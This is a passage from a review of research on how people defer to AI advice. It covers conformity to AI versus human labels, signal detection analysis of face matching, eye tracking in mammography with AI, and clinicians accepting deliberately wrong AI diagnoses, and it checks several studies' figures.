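Among people who changed their first answer, the researchers found no significant difference in how far they moved it. People who were surer of their first answer were less likely to change it, and changed it less when they did. The label also affected how much people gained from the advice. On paintings, the same advice raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points with the AI label but by only 7.1 with the human label.

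The model fits these results well, with two reservations. Someone who already agreed with the advice could move the slider further towards the same answer, so moving it is not always conformity. Participants also said which source they thought was better only after finishing the tasks, so following the advice may have influenced their opinion of its source. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting and sarcasm tasks in Britain and Asia. British participants' opinion of the source again affected whether they moved the slider but not how far. In Asia, the effect on whether participants moved it was too small to be sure of.

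If the label works mainly through beliefs about what people and machines are good at, people should follow machines more on tasks that seem to suit machines. Hertz and Wiese tested this in 2018 by having people count and compare dots, or read emotions from photographs of eyes, after seeing answers from a human, a robot or a computer. People conformed equally to all three on the dot task, but conformed less to the computer than to the human when reading emotions. Hertz and Wiese concluded that the computer had more informational influence on the counting task. Allan and colleagues point out that the only direct support for this conclusion was that participants rated the computer as better at analysis. The study didn't vary how accurate or informative the computer appeared.

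Riva and colleagues found a sharper contrast by showing advice from both sources at once. In their first study, 156 people had seven seconds to judge how many dots were on a screen, then saw one estimate labelled as an AI's and another as a human's. One was 15% too high and the other 15% too low. Participants' estimates ended up closer to the AI's. In a second study, 102 people judged how well certain concepts described evocative pictures, and they sided more with the human.

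Newer evidence is less clear-cut. In *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) asked 354 people in South Korea both measurable questions, such as how many blue shapes were in a picture, and questions of interpretation, such as the personality of someone in a photograph. Each participant saw four opinions, attributed either to well-known AI services or to people with common Korean names. Participants conformed more to the AI services overall, and the gap did not differ reliably between the two kinds of question. Several years of using chatbots may have widened the range of things people think AI is good at, but this experiment differed from earlier ones in too many other ways to be sure.

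It is hard to say which kind of task an image comparison is. Whether two photographs show the same face has one right answer, like a count of dots, but people also think of recognising faces as a human skill. Other researchers have directly compared AI and human labels on X-ray advice and on face pairs.

### Whether the two explanations compete

Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, tried to measure informational and normative influence in the same experiment. Sixty people recruited online, none of them with a background in computer science, played an assistant physician who had to choose between appendicitis and diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. They saw one symptom, which pointed to the right disease two-thirds of the time, and the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, human or AI, who were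 also right two-thirds of the time. The researchers then estimated how much weight people gave each source:

log odds of appendicitis = bias + w₁ × symptom + w₂ × human diagnoses + w₃ × AI diagnoses

Each term after the bias is the strength of the evidence from that source, and someone who followed Bayes' rule would give each a weight of 1. Participants gave too much weight to their own clue, the symptom (1.41), and slightly too little to AI colleagues (0.87), while human colleagues got a weight of 1.00. If the symptom points to appendicitis but two colleagues diagnose diverticulitis, the correct chance of diverticulitis is 67%. Leaving out the small bias, the participants' weights give about 60% if the colleagues are human and 56% if they are AIs.

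Zhong and colleagues found that more evidence raised people's confidence to a similar degree whether it came from humans or AIs, though their study was only large enough to rule out a big difference. Participants gave human advice extra weight, which the researchers interpret as normative influence. That is debatable, because the human advisers were imaginary and nobody was there to disapprove. The researchers acknowledge that participants would have behaved the same way if they had doubted that the AI was right two-thirds of the time.

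Their second study strengthens this doubt. Another 50 people saw a bar chart of each adviser's accuracy, which varied from case to case. The preference for humans disappeared, and participants gave both kinds of adviser a weight of about 0.30. People may have favoured humans in the first study partly because it stated the accuracies only once, at the start. But a weight of 0.30 means that participants made poor use of all the advice. Even when the evidence made one disease 99% likely, they chose it only 68% of the time.

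Other results also suggest that machines exert little social pressure. Most studies that Riva and colleagues reviewed found that people don't conform to robots when the right answer is clear. Tsuchiya and Baba had 348 people predict things like strangers' incomes with advice from AIs. Presenting a panel of AIs in a more human way did not increase the pressure to conform on average. People did rely too much on unanimous panels, but less so when one AI's advice differed. This resembles peer pressure, but agreement among three advisers is also stronger evidence than a two-to-one split, unless the advisers share the same faults.

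Lee and colleagues' participants also reported how socially excluded they felt. Those who felt more excluded followed the AI less, which is the opposite of what might be expected if people followed it to feel accepted. Feeling excluded made no detectable difference to how much participants followed humans.

In the experiments of *Reciprocity of social influence*, people gave more weight to a partner who had taken their own advice. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* reports a similar effect with a robot. Most image classifiers cannot gain influence this way. A mammography system, for example, usually gives the same answer whatever the radiologist thinks.

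The crowd-workers' discomfort fits these findings more easily if it was a response to the people who supplied the AI. A robot in a laboratory is at most another participant, but an AI supplied by an employer looks like part of the job. Informational influence best explains why people follow an AI when the image is hard to judge or their memory is weak, and normative influence may explain why some follow it when they can see that it is wrong. But both can affect the same decision, as when a radiologist is unsure about a scan and knows that the hospital records every disagreement with the AI.

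A better test would use easy and hard images, vary whether an employer can see when participants disagree with the AI, and later ask participants in private what they had believed. Those who had conformed under pressure would probably give their own answer, and those the AI had persuaded would probably repeat the AI's.

What an organisation should do about over-reliance depends on why people defer to the AI. Accurate information about when the AI fails can help someone who trusts it too much, but it does little for someone who already knows that the answer is wrong and is afraid to say so. Norms can also be useful. Allan and colleagues suggest that doctors could follow a protocol of acting on less certain AI findings when the possible disease is life-threatening, which is sensible if a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm. But a hospital that requires a written reason for overruling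 the AI, and none for accepting it, pushes its staff to agree even when the AI is wrong.

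## What a label does to looking and judging

An AI's answer can mislead the person checking it in two ways. The person may look less carefully at the image, or may look just as carefully but require less evidence before agreeing. If a system wrongly labels two photographs "same person", a border officer who studies both has at least seen the evidence of the mistake, but one who only glances at them because of the label has no grounds for overruling it.

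### Telling the two apart

Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory, which assumes that every pair of faces gives the viewer some amount of evidence that they belong to one person. Same-person pairs give more evidence on average, but some pairs of strangers look more alike than some same-person pairs. The viewer answers "same person" whenever the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off, called the criterion. The criterion works like the threshold of a facial recognition system, but researchers can't observe it directly. They infer it from the hit rate, which is another name for sensitivity, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of different-person pairs that the viewer accepts.

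d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

criterion = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The first result, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the viewer can tell the two kinds of pair apart, and a d′ of 0 means the viewer can't tell them apart at all. A positive criterion means the viewer leans towards answering "different people", and a negative one means the viewer leans towards "same person".

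If a label makes people look less carefully, d′ should fall. If it only changes how much evidence they require, d′ should stay the same and the criterion should move.

### Labels on pairs of faces

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, simulated the work of an officer supervising passport gates. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged whether 210 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Only 15 pairs showed two different people. A coloured label in the corner of the screen read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, the label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels and the second to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

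| Instruction | Type of pair | Accuracy, right label | Accuracy, "unresolved" | Accuracy, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels therefore influenced even people who were trying to ignore them. When two different people were labelled "same", the second group did no better than chance.

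In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann first gave participants reasons to trust the labels. No label was wrong in the first two-thirds of the session, and for the first third participants learned the right answer after every pair. When wrong labels appeared in the last third, accuracy on same-person pairs was 25 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one, and accuracy on different-person pairs was 39 points lower. The 39-point gap is unreliable because each participant saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that these participants had begun attending to the labels instead of the faces.

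Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the idea of diverted attention with 376 volunteers in Maryland. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs of faces in a paper booklet, using a seven-point scale from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. Some booklets had no labels. In the others, every pair was labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or by another human. Each pair had one label in half of these booklets and the opposite label in the other half, so the labels were right only half the time, no better than guessing.

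The researchers left out 33 volunteers who had misjudged easy pairs of celebrities. The rest gave these results, counting any degree of confidence that the faces matched as "same":

| Label | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

For the pairs with the label "same person", z(0.72) is about 0.58 and z(0.25) is about −0.67, so:

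d′ = 0.58 − (−0.67) = 1.25

criterion = −½ (0.58 − 0.67) ≈ 0.05

The small difference from the d′ in the table comes from rounding the two rates.

The criterion clearly differed between the two labels. Volunteers needed less evidence to accept a match when the label said "same person" than when it said "different people", and they wrongly accepted 25% of different-person pairs instead of 17%. The difference in d′ was small enough to be due to chance. That doesn't prove attention was unaffected, because a test with 12 pairs could miss a modest loss. But the seven-point scale let Howard and colleagues repeat the analysis at six cut-offs, and volunteers' overall ability to tell the pairs apart was almost identical with either label and with none.

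The label had a modest effect on average, moving ratings by 0.39 of a step on the seven-point scale. Around the middle of the scale, however, the effect was equivalent to a full step, enough to change "not sure" to "somewhat certain" of a match.

Whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human made no detectable difference. Changing the label from "different people" to "same person" raised false alarms by 8.7 percentage points in the computer group and 8.3 in the human group. Yet Howard and colleagues had asked volunteers beforehand whether they trusted the source to identify a person, and 18% said no about a human, compared with 8% about a computer. This agrees with Allan and colleagues' results. It also suggests that how much people say they trust machines is a poor predictor of how far a machine's label will sway them.

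Applying the same formulas to Fysh and Bindemann's averages also suggests that the labels mostly shifted the criterion. In the group that checked the labels, d′ was about 0.94 for pairs labelled "different" and 0.99 for pairs labelled "same", while the criterion fell from 0.06 to −0.54. For "unresolved" pairs, d′ was slightly higher, at 1.14, which could mean that the other labels diverted some attention. But each participant saw only three different-person pairs marked "unresolved", so the difference could easily be noise.

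Neither calculation rules out what Fysh and Bindemann suspected about their third group. Howard and colleagues' volunteers got no feedback, so they couldn't learn from experience to trust the labels, and they had unlimited time to study the faces. A border officer who has seen a passport gate be right thousands of times may well stop looking closely.

### When moving the criterion is sensible

A person should require less evidence for a match when a reliable source has already reported one. Bayes' rule gives the ideal size of the adjustment. If a label is right in a share *p* of cases, and its errors are independent of the person's, the criterion for pairs labelled "different" should be higher than for pairs labelled "same" by:

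ideal shift = 2 × ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, d′ was about 1.3 and the shift was 0.22, which would be ideal if the labels were right 54% of the time. They were right 50% of the time, so the volunteers gave them only slightly too much weight.

In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, three-quarters of the labels that gave a verdict were right. The ideal shift was therefore about 2.3, but participants moved by only about 0.6. They made more mistakes when the label was wrong, yet overall they gave the labels too little weight. A drop in accuracy on wrong labels therefore doesn't by itself show that someone relies on a machine too much, because anyone who gives a fallible source any weight will sometimes be misled by it.

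The formula suits these experiments because the researchers chose which pairs to label wrongly without regard to how alike the faces looked. The ideal shift is smaller when people make some of the same errors as a real algorithm.

### Looking for a cancer

A person comparing two passport photographs can see both from the start, but a mammogram reader has to find a possible cancer before judging it. An AI can therefore affect the reader's search as well as the judgement. Researchers study the search with eye trackers, cameras that record where the eyes pause. Each pause is called a fixation.

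Much of the early work concerned computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. CAD sometimes made people look for longer. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* reported in 2015 on a British study of colon scans in which CAD drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner but also made readers spend longer on the scans. In a more recent pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists who had the marks on screen also looked at the lesion sooner and for longer, spent more time on the image and looked over more of the lungs.

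In mammography, AI seems to narrow the search. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms with and without AI (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025). Half the women had cancer. With AI, the area around the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Total reading time hardly changed. Their accuracy, measured by AUC, rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

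So looking at less of the image can be efficient if the AI points to the right places. But Gommers and colleagues' results are averages over all the cases, and the danger is in the cancers that the AI misses.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) designed a test around such cases in *Automation bias in action*. Ten experienced readers from the British screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again with it six weeks later. The AI drew a box around any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. It missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms and marked something in another 14 from women without cancer.

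| Cases | Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI missed the cancer | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| AI missed the cancer | Fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| AI raised a false alarm | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |
| AI raised a false alarm | Length of a fixation | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

A typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers alone, but only five or six with an AI that had missed all of them. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers attributed this to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". Their eye-tracking data give that explanation only limited support. Over a half-minute reading, the change in fixation rate amounts to about one fewer fixation. That fixation might have landed on the tumour, but an overall rate can't show whether it would have. AuntMinnie's news article *Incorrect AI suggestions influence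 reader performance on mammography* also made the change sound larger than it was, stating that fixations became shorter as well as rarer when the AI missed a cancer. In Taib and colleagues' abstract, the shorter fixations occurred on false alarms.

Automation bias alone also doesn't easily explain the false alarms. Readers recalled fewer healthy women when the AI had marked something, whereas following the boxes would have led them to recall more. Seeing low scores from the AI may have reassured them. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which the AI had drawn three boxes, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did so with AI.

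Alternatively, because everyone read without AI first, readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, but it would not readily explain why, as Hall reports, eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. With ten readers and 14 cases of each kind, the study can't settle the matter, but the loss of four or five cancers out of 14 is too large to ignore.

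### Why both explanations may be right

A message can change a searcher's criterion even if it doesn't point to any part of the image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 students to look for cancers in 300 mammograms, a tenth of which contained one. A message beside the image, such as "Cancer Present", was right about two-thirds of the time. Students were much readier to report a cancer when the message suggested one. On average, their ability to tell images with a cancer from those without (d′) did not reliably change, although the effect varied with the wording and with whether a message appeared on every image. Wrong suggested grades for whole mammograms also misled radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

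Marks on the image itself can do more. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, 19 people without medical expertise searched mammograms on which a red box sometimes appeared. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell whether a cancer was there, was highest when the box was on the cancer and lowest when it was somewhere else, lower even than with no box. Distraction would explain this if a misplaced box drew their eyes to the wrong place. But misplaced boxes also led them to report cancers in healthy breasts, so distraction was not the only effect.

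These results make sense if detecting a cancer takes two steps:

chance of detecting = chance of looking at it × chance of recognising it once seen

Suppose a reader looks at 90% of cancers and recognises 80% of those. The reader then detects 72%, close to the result for readers without AI in Taib and colleagues' study. Detection could fall to 39% because the reader looked at only 49% of the cancers, because the reader recognised only 43% of those seen, or because both rates fell by smaller amounts. To tell these apart, we would need to know whether the reader's eyes landed on each missed cancer. A person comparing two photographs side by side is almost certain to look at both, so a label mostly affects the judgement.

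Both steps may also suffer because the reader doesn't expect to find anything. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier research showing that people looking for something rare stop searching sooner and require more evidence before reporting it. When a good AI leaves a mammogram unmarked, cancer is even less likely, and a reader who knows this has a reason to do both.

This effect could be stronger in clinics than in laboratories. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, noted in Diagnostic Imaging that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have the disease, and that misses become more common as a disease becomes rarer. Taib and colleagues' AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, so readers had little reason to trust it when it flagged nothing. Readers using a system that misses far fewer would have better reason to trust it, but fewer chances to learn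 when they shouldn't.

People may search an image less thoroughly when they know that an AI's marks will appear later, so having them search first may not be enough to make their search thorough. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this with 52 non-experts looking for tiny clusters of calcium in artificial images. Before the marks appeared, participants covered less of the image than when they expected no marks, but they did not miss significantly more of the targets that the software had left unmarked.

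## Accepting wrong readings of medical images

Unlike a cancer the AI leaves unmarked, a wrong grade or diagnosis gives clinicians an answer to reject, and they have years of training to help them do so. Researchers test how often they succeed by deliberately mixing wrong answers in with right ones.

### Wrong grades on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is. In its simple form, the scale runs from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (very probably cancer), and a grade of 4 or 5 usually leads to a biopsy. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a grade that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten of these grades were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were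 wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. In it, Dratsch said it was surprising that wrong suggestions had affected even this group. Suggestions that were too high swayed the inexperienced radiologists more than the other groups. On the researchers' measure of bias, the inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced group 2.4 and the very experienced group 1.2.

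A radiologist who copied every suggestion from the system would have been right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the table's figures for right suggestions hold for those 28, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% of the 40, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%. The first two groups would therefore have done better by copying the system.

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives three reasons not to apply these figures to clinics: the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The simulation probably matters least, since the radiologists believed the system was real. The high error rate could have affected the result in either direction, because frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious.

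The ten correct suggestions also make the radiologists' trust look more reasonable. Someone who knew nothing about the system beforehand, and knew that all ten suggestions were right, could estimate its accuracy with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases:

(10 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 92%

A radiologist who is less sure of their own grade than of the system's should usually accept the system's. The radiologists were therefore partly responding sensibly to misleading evidence.

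A more serious problem is that nobody graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. In another experiment, reported in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents (doctors training to be radiologists) graded mammograms without AI. Their grades exactly matched those of two experts for 46.6% of breasts. If Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced radiologists were about as accurate on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 33 points and wrong ones lowered it by 27. The images and readers differed, so this is only a rough illustration, but the harm was probably much smaller than 60 points.

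### The same wrong diagnosis from a machine or a doctor

The radiologists might have followed a colleague's wrong grades just as readily. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from "CHEST-AI" and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist named Dr. S. Johnson, and described both as performing as well as experts. Human experts had prepared all the advice.

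Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ reliably. But the label made no detectable difference to either group's diagnoses. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and the other physicians about 38 points less. Howard and colleagues found the same mismatch between stated trust and behaviour with labels on faces. Radiologists who tell a hospital survey that they are sceptical of AI may still fail to catch its errors.

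Noticing that advice is poor didn't reliably stop people from accepting it, either. Radiologists rated wrong advice about a full point lower than right advice, and both groups were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong. The two groups responded to the two wrong diagnoses as follows:

| Response to the two wrong diagnoses | Radiologists | Expected if all were alike | Other physicians | Expected if all were alike |
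|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted both | 27.5% | 24.6% | 41.7% | 38.7% |
| Accepted one | 44.2% | 50.0% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 25.4% | 17.3% | 14.3% |

The "expected" columns are a reason for caution about Gaube and colleagues' conclusion that some doctors are consistently susceptible to wrong advice and others consistently critical. They show what would happen if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, and every other physician the same 62% chance. The real figures are only slightly more spread out. Two wrong diagnoses per person are too few to identify a susceptible doctor.

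### Changing an answer already given

Neither experiment recorded what participants thought before they saw the advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) did so in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them. Each participant looked for fractures and other problems in three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn from a set of 21. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI and, finally, the AI's diagnosis. The AI was real, but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

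After seeing the diagnosis, students reported changing their minds 32.7% of the time and qualified radiographers 19.3% of the time. The effect on accuracy depended on whether the AI was right:

| Group | AI's diagnosis | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | Right | 50.5% | 65.2% |
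| Qualified radiographers | Wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Qualified radiographers gained slightly more than students from right diagnoses and lost less than half as much from wrong ones. Comparing their earlier and final answers shows that the AI influenced them. Their final accuracy was almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong, because it happened to be wrong on examinations that people found easier. An experiment that records only final answers, as Dratsch and colleagues' did, could therefore miss the AI's influence.

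The changes in accuracy are approximate. Participants first judged single images but gave their final answers about whole examinations, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the other views. Many also took part on mobile phones, which are poorly suited to looking for fractures. Each participant judged only three examinations, so the differences in accuracy between students and qualified radiographers could be due to chance. The difference in how often they changed their minds probably was not.

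Cîrlig and colleagues asked people why they changed their answers. Four weeks after their first reading, the ten residents saw the same mammograms again, along with their own earlier grades and the output of a commercial AI system. They changed 216 of 2,230 grades (9.7%) and chose a reason for each change from a short list:

| Reason | Changed grades | Only confidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted a finding they had overlooked | 36.6% | 5.5% |
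| They trusted the AI over their own first judgement | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

If the AI draws a resident's attention to an overlooked spot, the resident can examine it and decide whether it is suspicious. A resident who simply trusts the AI over their own judgement may be right to do so, because a system can deserve more trust than a beginner, but has no way to tell when the system is wrong. Residents changed about a quarter of the grades they had given with the two lowest levels of confidence, but only 3.6% of those given with the highest.

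The AI's output also affected whether residents raised or lowered their grades. Of the grades they changed, 63 of 66 went up when the AI reported high suspicion, and 67 of 79 went down when it found nothing. In all, 131 changes moved the resident's grade closer to the experts' and 80 moved it further away, and exact agreement barely rose, from 46.6% to 47.6%. The gain was larger for the most important cases, the breasts that the experts had graded 4 or 5. Residents gave 82.3% of these a grade of 4 or 5 after seeing the AI's output, up from 72.0%, and the share of other breasts they graded that high did not rise.

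The residents' confidence is harder to judge. It rose in 372 readings and fell in only 57, a much more lopsided change than the modest improvement in their grades. But Cîrlig and colleagues had no comparison group that reread the images without AI. Some grades would have changed anyway, and people may feel surer the second time they see an image.

### A right grade with a wrong plan

A wrong AI answer can also affect what a doctor decides to do about a finding. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 residents, who read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each description came with an AI's estimate of the chance of cancer, such as 20% or 80%, and a short interpretation. For every case, some residents saw an estimate that fitted the description and the others saw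 one that was badly wrong. The residents then chose a BI-RADS grade and a management plan, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

Wrong estimates made little difference to the ten senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology. They chose the right plan in 90.7% of cases with right estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. The ten junior residents' accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. For descriptions of cancer, it fell from 92% to 48%, which in a clinic would mean delayed biopsies for some women with cancer.

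In 19.4% of the cases that residents graded correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still chose a management plan that fitted the estimate. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues interpret this as residents classifying findings independently but following the estimate when deciding what to do. As support, they cite the opposite combination, a wrong grade with a right plan, which occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

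The 4.3% doesn't fit the study's other results. With wrong estimates, residents gave 93 right grades and 101 right plans in 150 evaluations. If 19.4% of the correctly graded cases got a wrong plan, that is 18 cases, which leaves 75 with both right. The other 26 right plans, 17% of all evaluations, must then have gone with wrong grades, so a right plan with a wrong grade was more common than a right grade with a wrong plan. There is still some evidence that plans are more vulnerable, since junior residents' accuracy fell 32 points on plans and 19 on grades. But each resident saw each case only once, so we can't know how many of the 18 wrong plans they would have chosen without the wrong estimates.

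Even so, correct grades don't guarantee correct decisions, and a hospital should check both when it tests an AI. It also shouldn't assume that residents will ignore estimates they doubt. Junior residents' median confidence was 3 out of 5 in the wrong estimates and 4 in the right ones, yet they often acted on the wrong ones. The residents read written descriptions of findings, so the results may not apply to a resident who has to find something on a mammogram.

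### Why the numbers differ so much

Wrong advice appears to lower accuracy by 60 points among inexperienced radiologists in one experiment and by 4 points among qualified radiographers in another. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers calculated these figures.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology staff, most of them pathologists, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share that one kind of DNA test needs. In 38 of 560 judgements (7%), someone who had been right followed the AI to the wrong side, and in 29 others, someone who had been wrong followed it to the right side. The AI thus did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though it brought estimates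 closer to the truth on average. Some of the 38 changes would probably have happened without the AI, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice.

The 7% is a share of all judgements, including the many in which the AI was right. Dratsch and colleagues' figures for wrong suggestions cover only the cases in which it was wrong. To compare the two, it helps to write the harm as a product:

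share of answers spoiled = (1 − a) × c × s

As before, *a* is the AI's accuracy and *c* is the share of its errors on which the person would have been right alone. The new term, *s*, is the share of those right answers that the person gives up. For Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced radiologists, 1 − *a* was 0.3. If *c* was about 0.47, as for Cîrlig and colleagues' residents, then *s* was about 0.58:

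0.3 × 0.47 × 0.58 ≈ 8%

Wrong AI advice may therefore have spoiled similar shares of people's answers in the experiment with the 60-point gap and the one with the 7% rate. By the same formula, the harm shrinks as an AI improves if people behave the same way. A system that was wrong 3% of the time would have spoiled 0.8% of the radiologists' grades. But people would have had even more reason to follow a more reliable system, so *s* might have been higher.

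Differences in scoring also affected the results. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit even if their alternative was also wrong. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had to choose exactly the right grade, which made their accuracy look worse. But rejecting a diagnosis took more work in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, because doctors who disagreed had to supply an alternative.

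The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. The report notes that automation bias also seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions. None of the clinicians in the experiments in this section could harm a patient by agreeing with a wrong answer, so they might behave differently in a hospital, and better scoring of their answers would not reveal those differences.

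### What expertise protects against

Experts give up a smaller share of their right answers than beginners do, so *s* is lower, but they start with more right answers, so *c* is higher.

The evidence that expertise lowers *s* is fairly consistent. In Rainey and colleagues' study, wrong AI diagnoses reduced the number of right answers, on balance, by about 16% among students and 6% among qualified radiographers. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many grades right as the inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and did no worse when it was right. This suggests that they were better at recognising errors, since mere stubbornness would also have made them reject more right suggestions.

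In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without a commercial AI. On half the scans, the AI marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. According to a summary by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, these false marks made all the readers more inclined to suspect an aneurysm, but very experienced neuroradiologists were less likely to accept them.

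The most accurate readers can lose the most accuracy from an AI's errors, even if they defer to it less often. Suppose an expert working alone would correctly read 90% of the images an AI gets wrong, but abandons a fifth of those correct answers after seeing the AI's. The expert's accuracy on these images falls by 18 percentage points. A beginner who would correctly read 40% and abandons two-fifths of those answers loses only 16 points. Something similar may have happened with older computer-aided detection software for mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that a 2013 study by Povyakalo and colleagues found the software raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered that of the six most discriminating by 14.5. Six readers is a small sample, but the result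 is a reason to include senior radiologists when testing how an AI affects its users.

Expertise also has to suit the task. The senior residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study had trained specifically in breast imaging, and they worked from written cases, so they did not have to find anything on an image. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study did have to read images, and they accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. The more experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but neither experience nor any other measured trait predicted who would accept wrong advice. Some of the wrong diagnoses also concerned places where radiologists often miss things themselves, such as behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs, which makes an AI's mistakes there harder for them to correct.

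Knowing about AI is a different kind of expertise, and there is less evidence that it helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received a language model's advice on six written cases, with serious errors planted in the advice for three of them. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. Since all 44 had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. But knowing in general that an AI can be wrong does little to help a doctor decide whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

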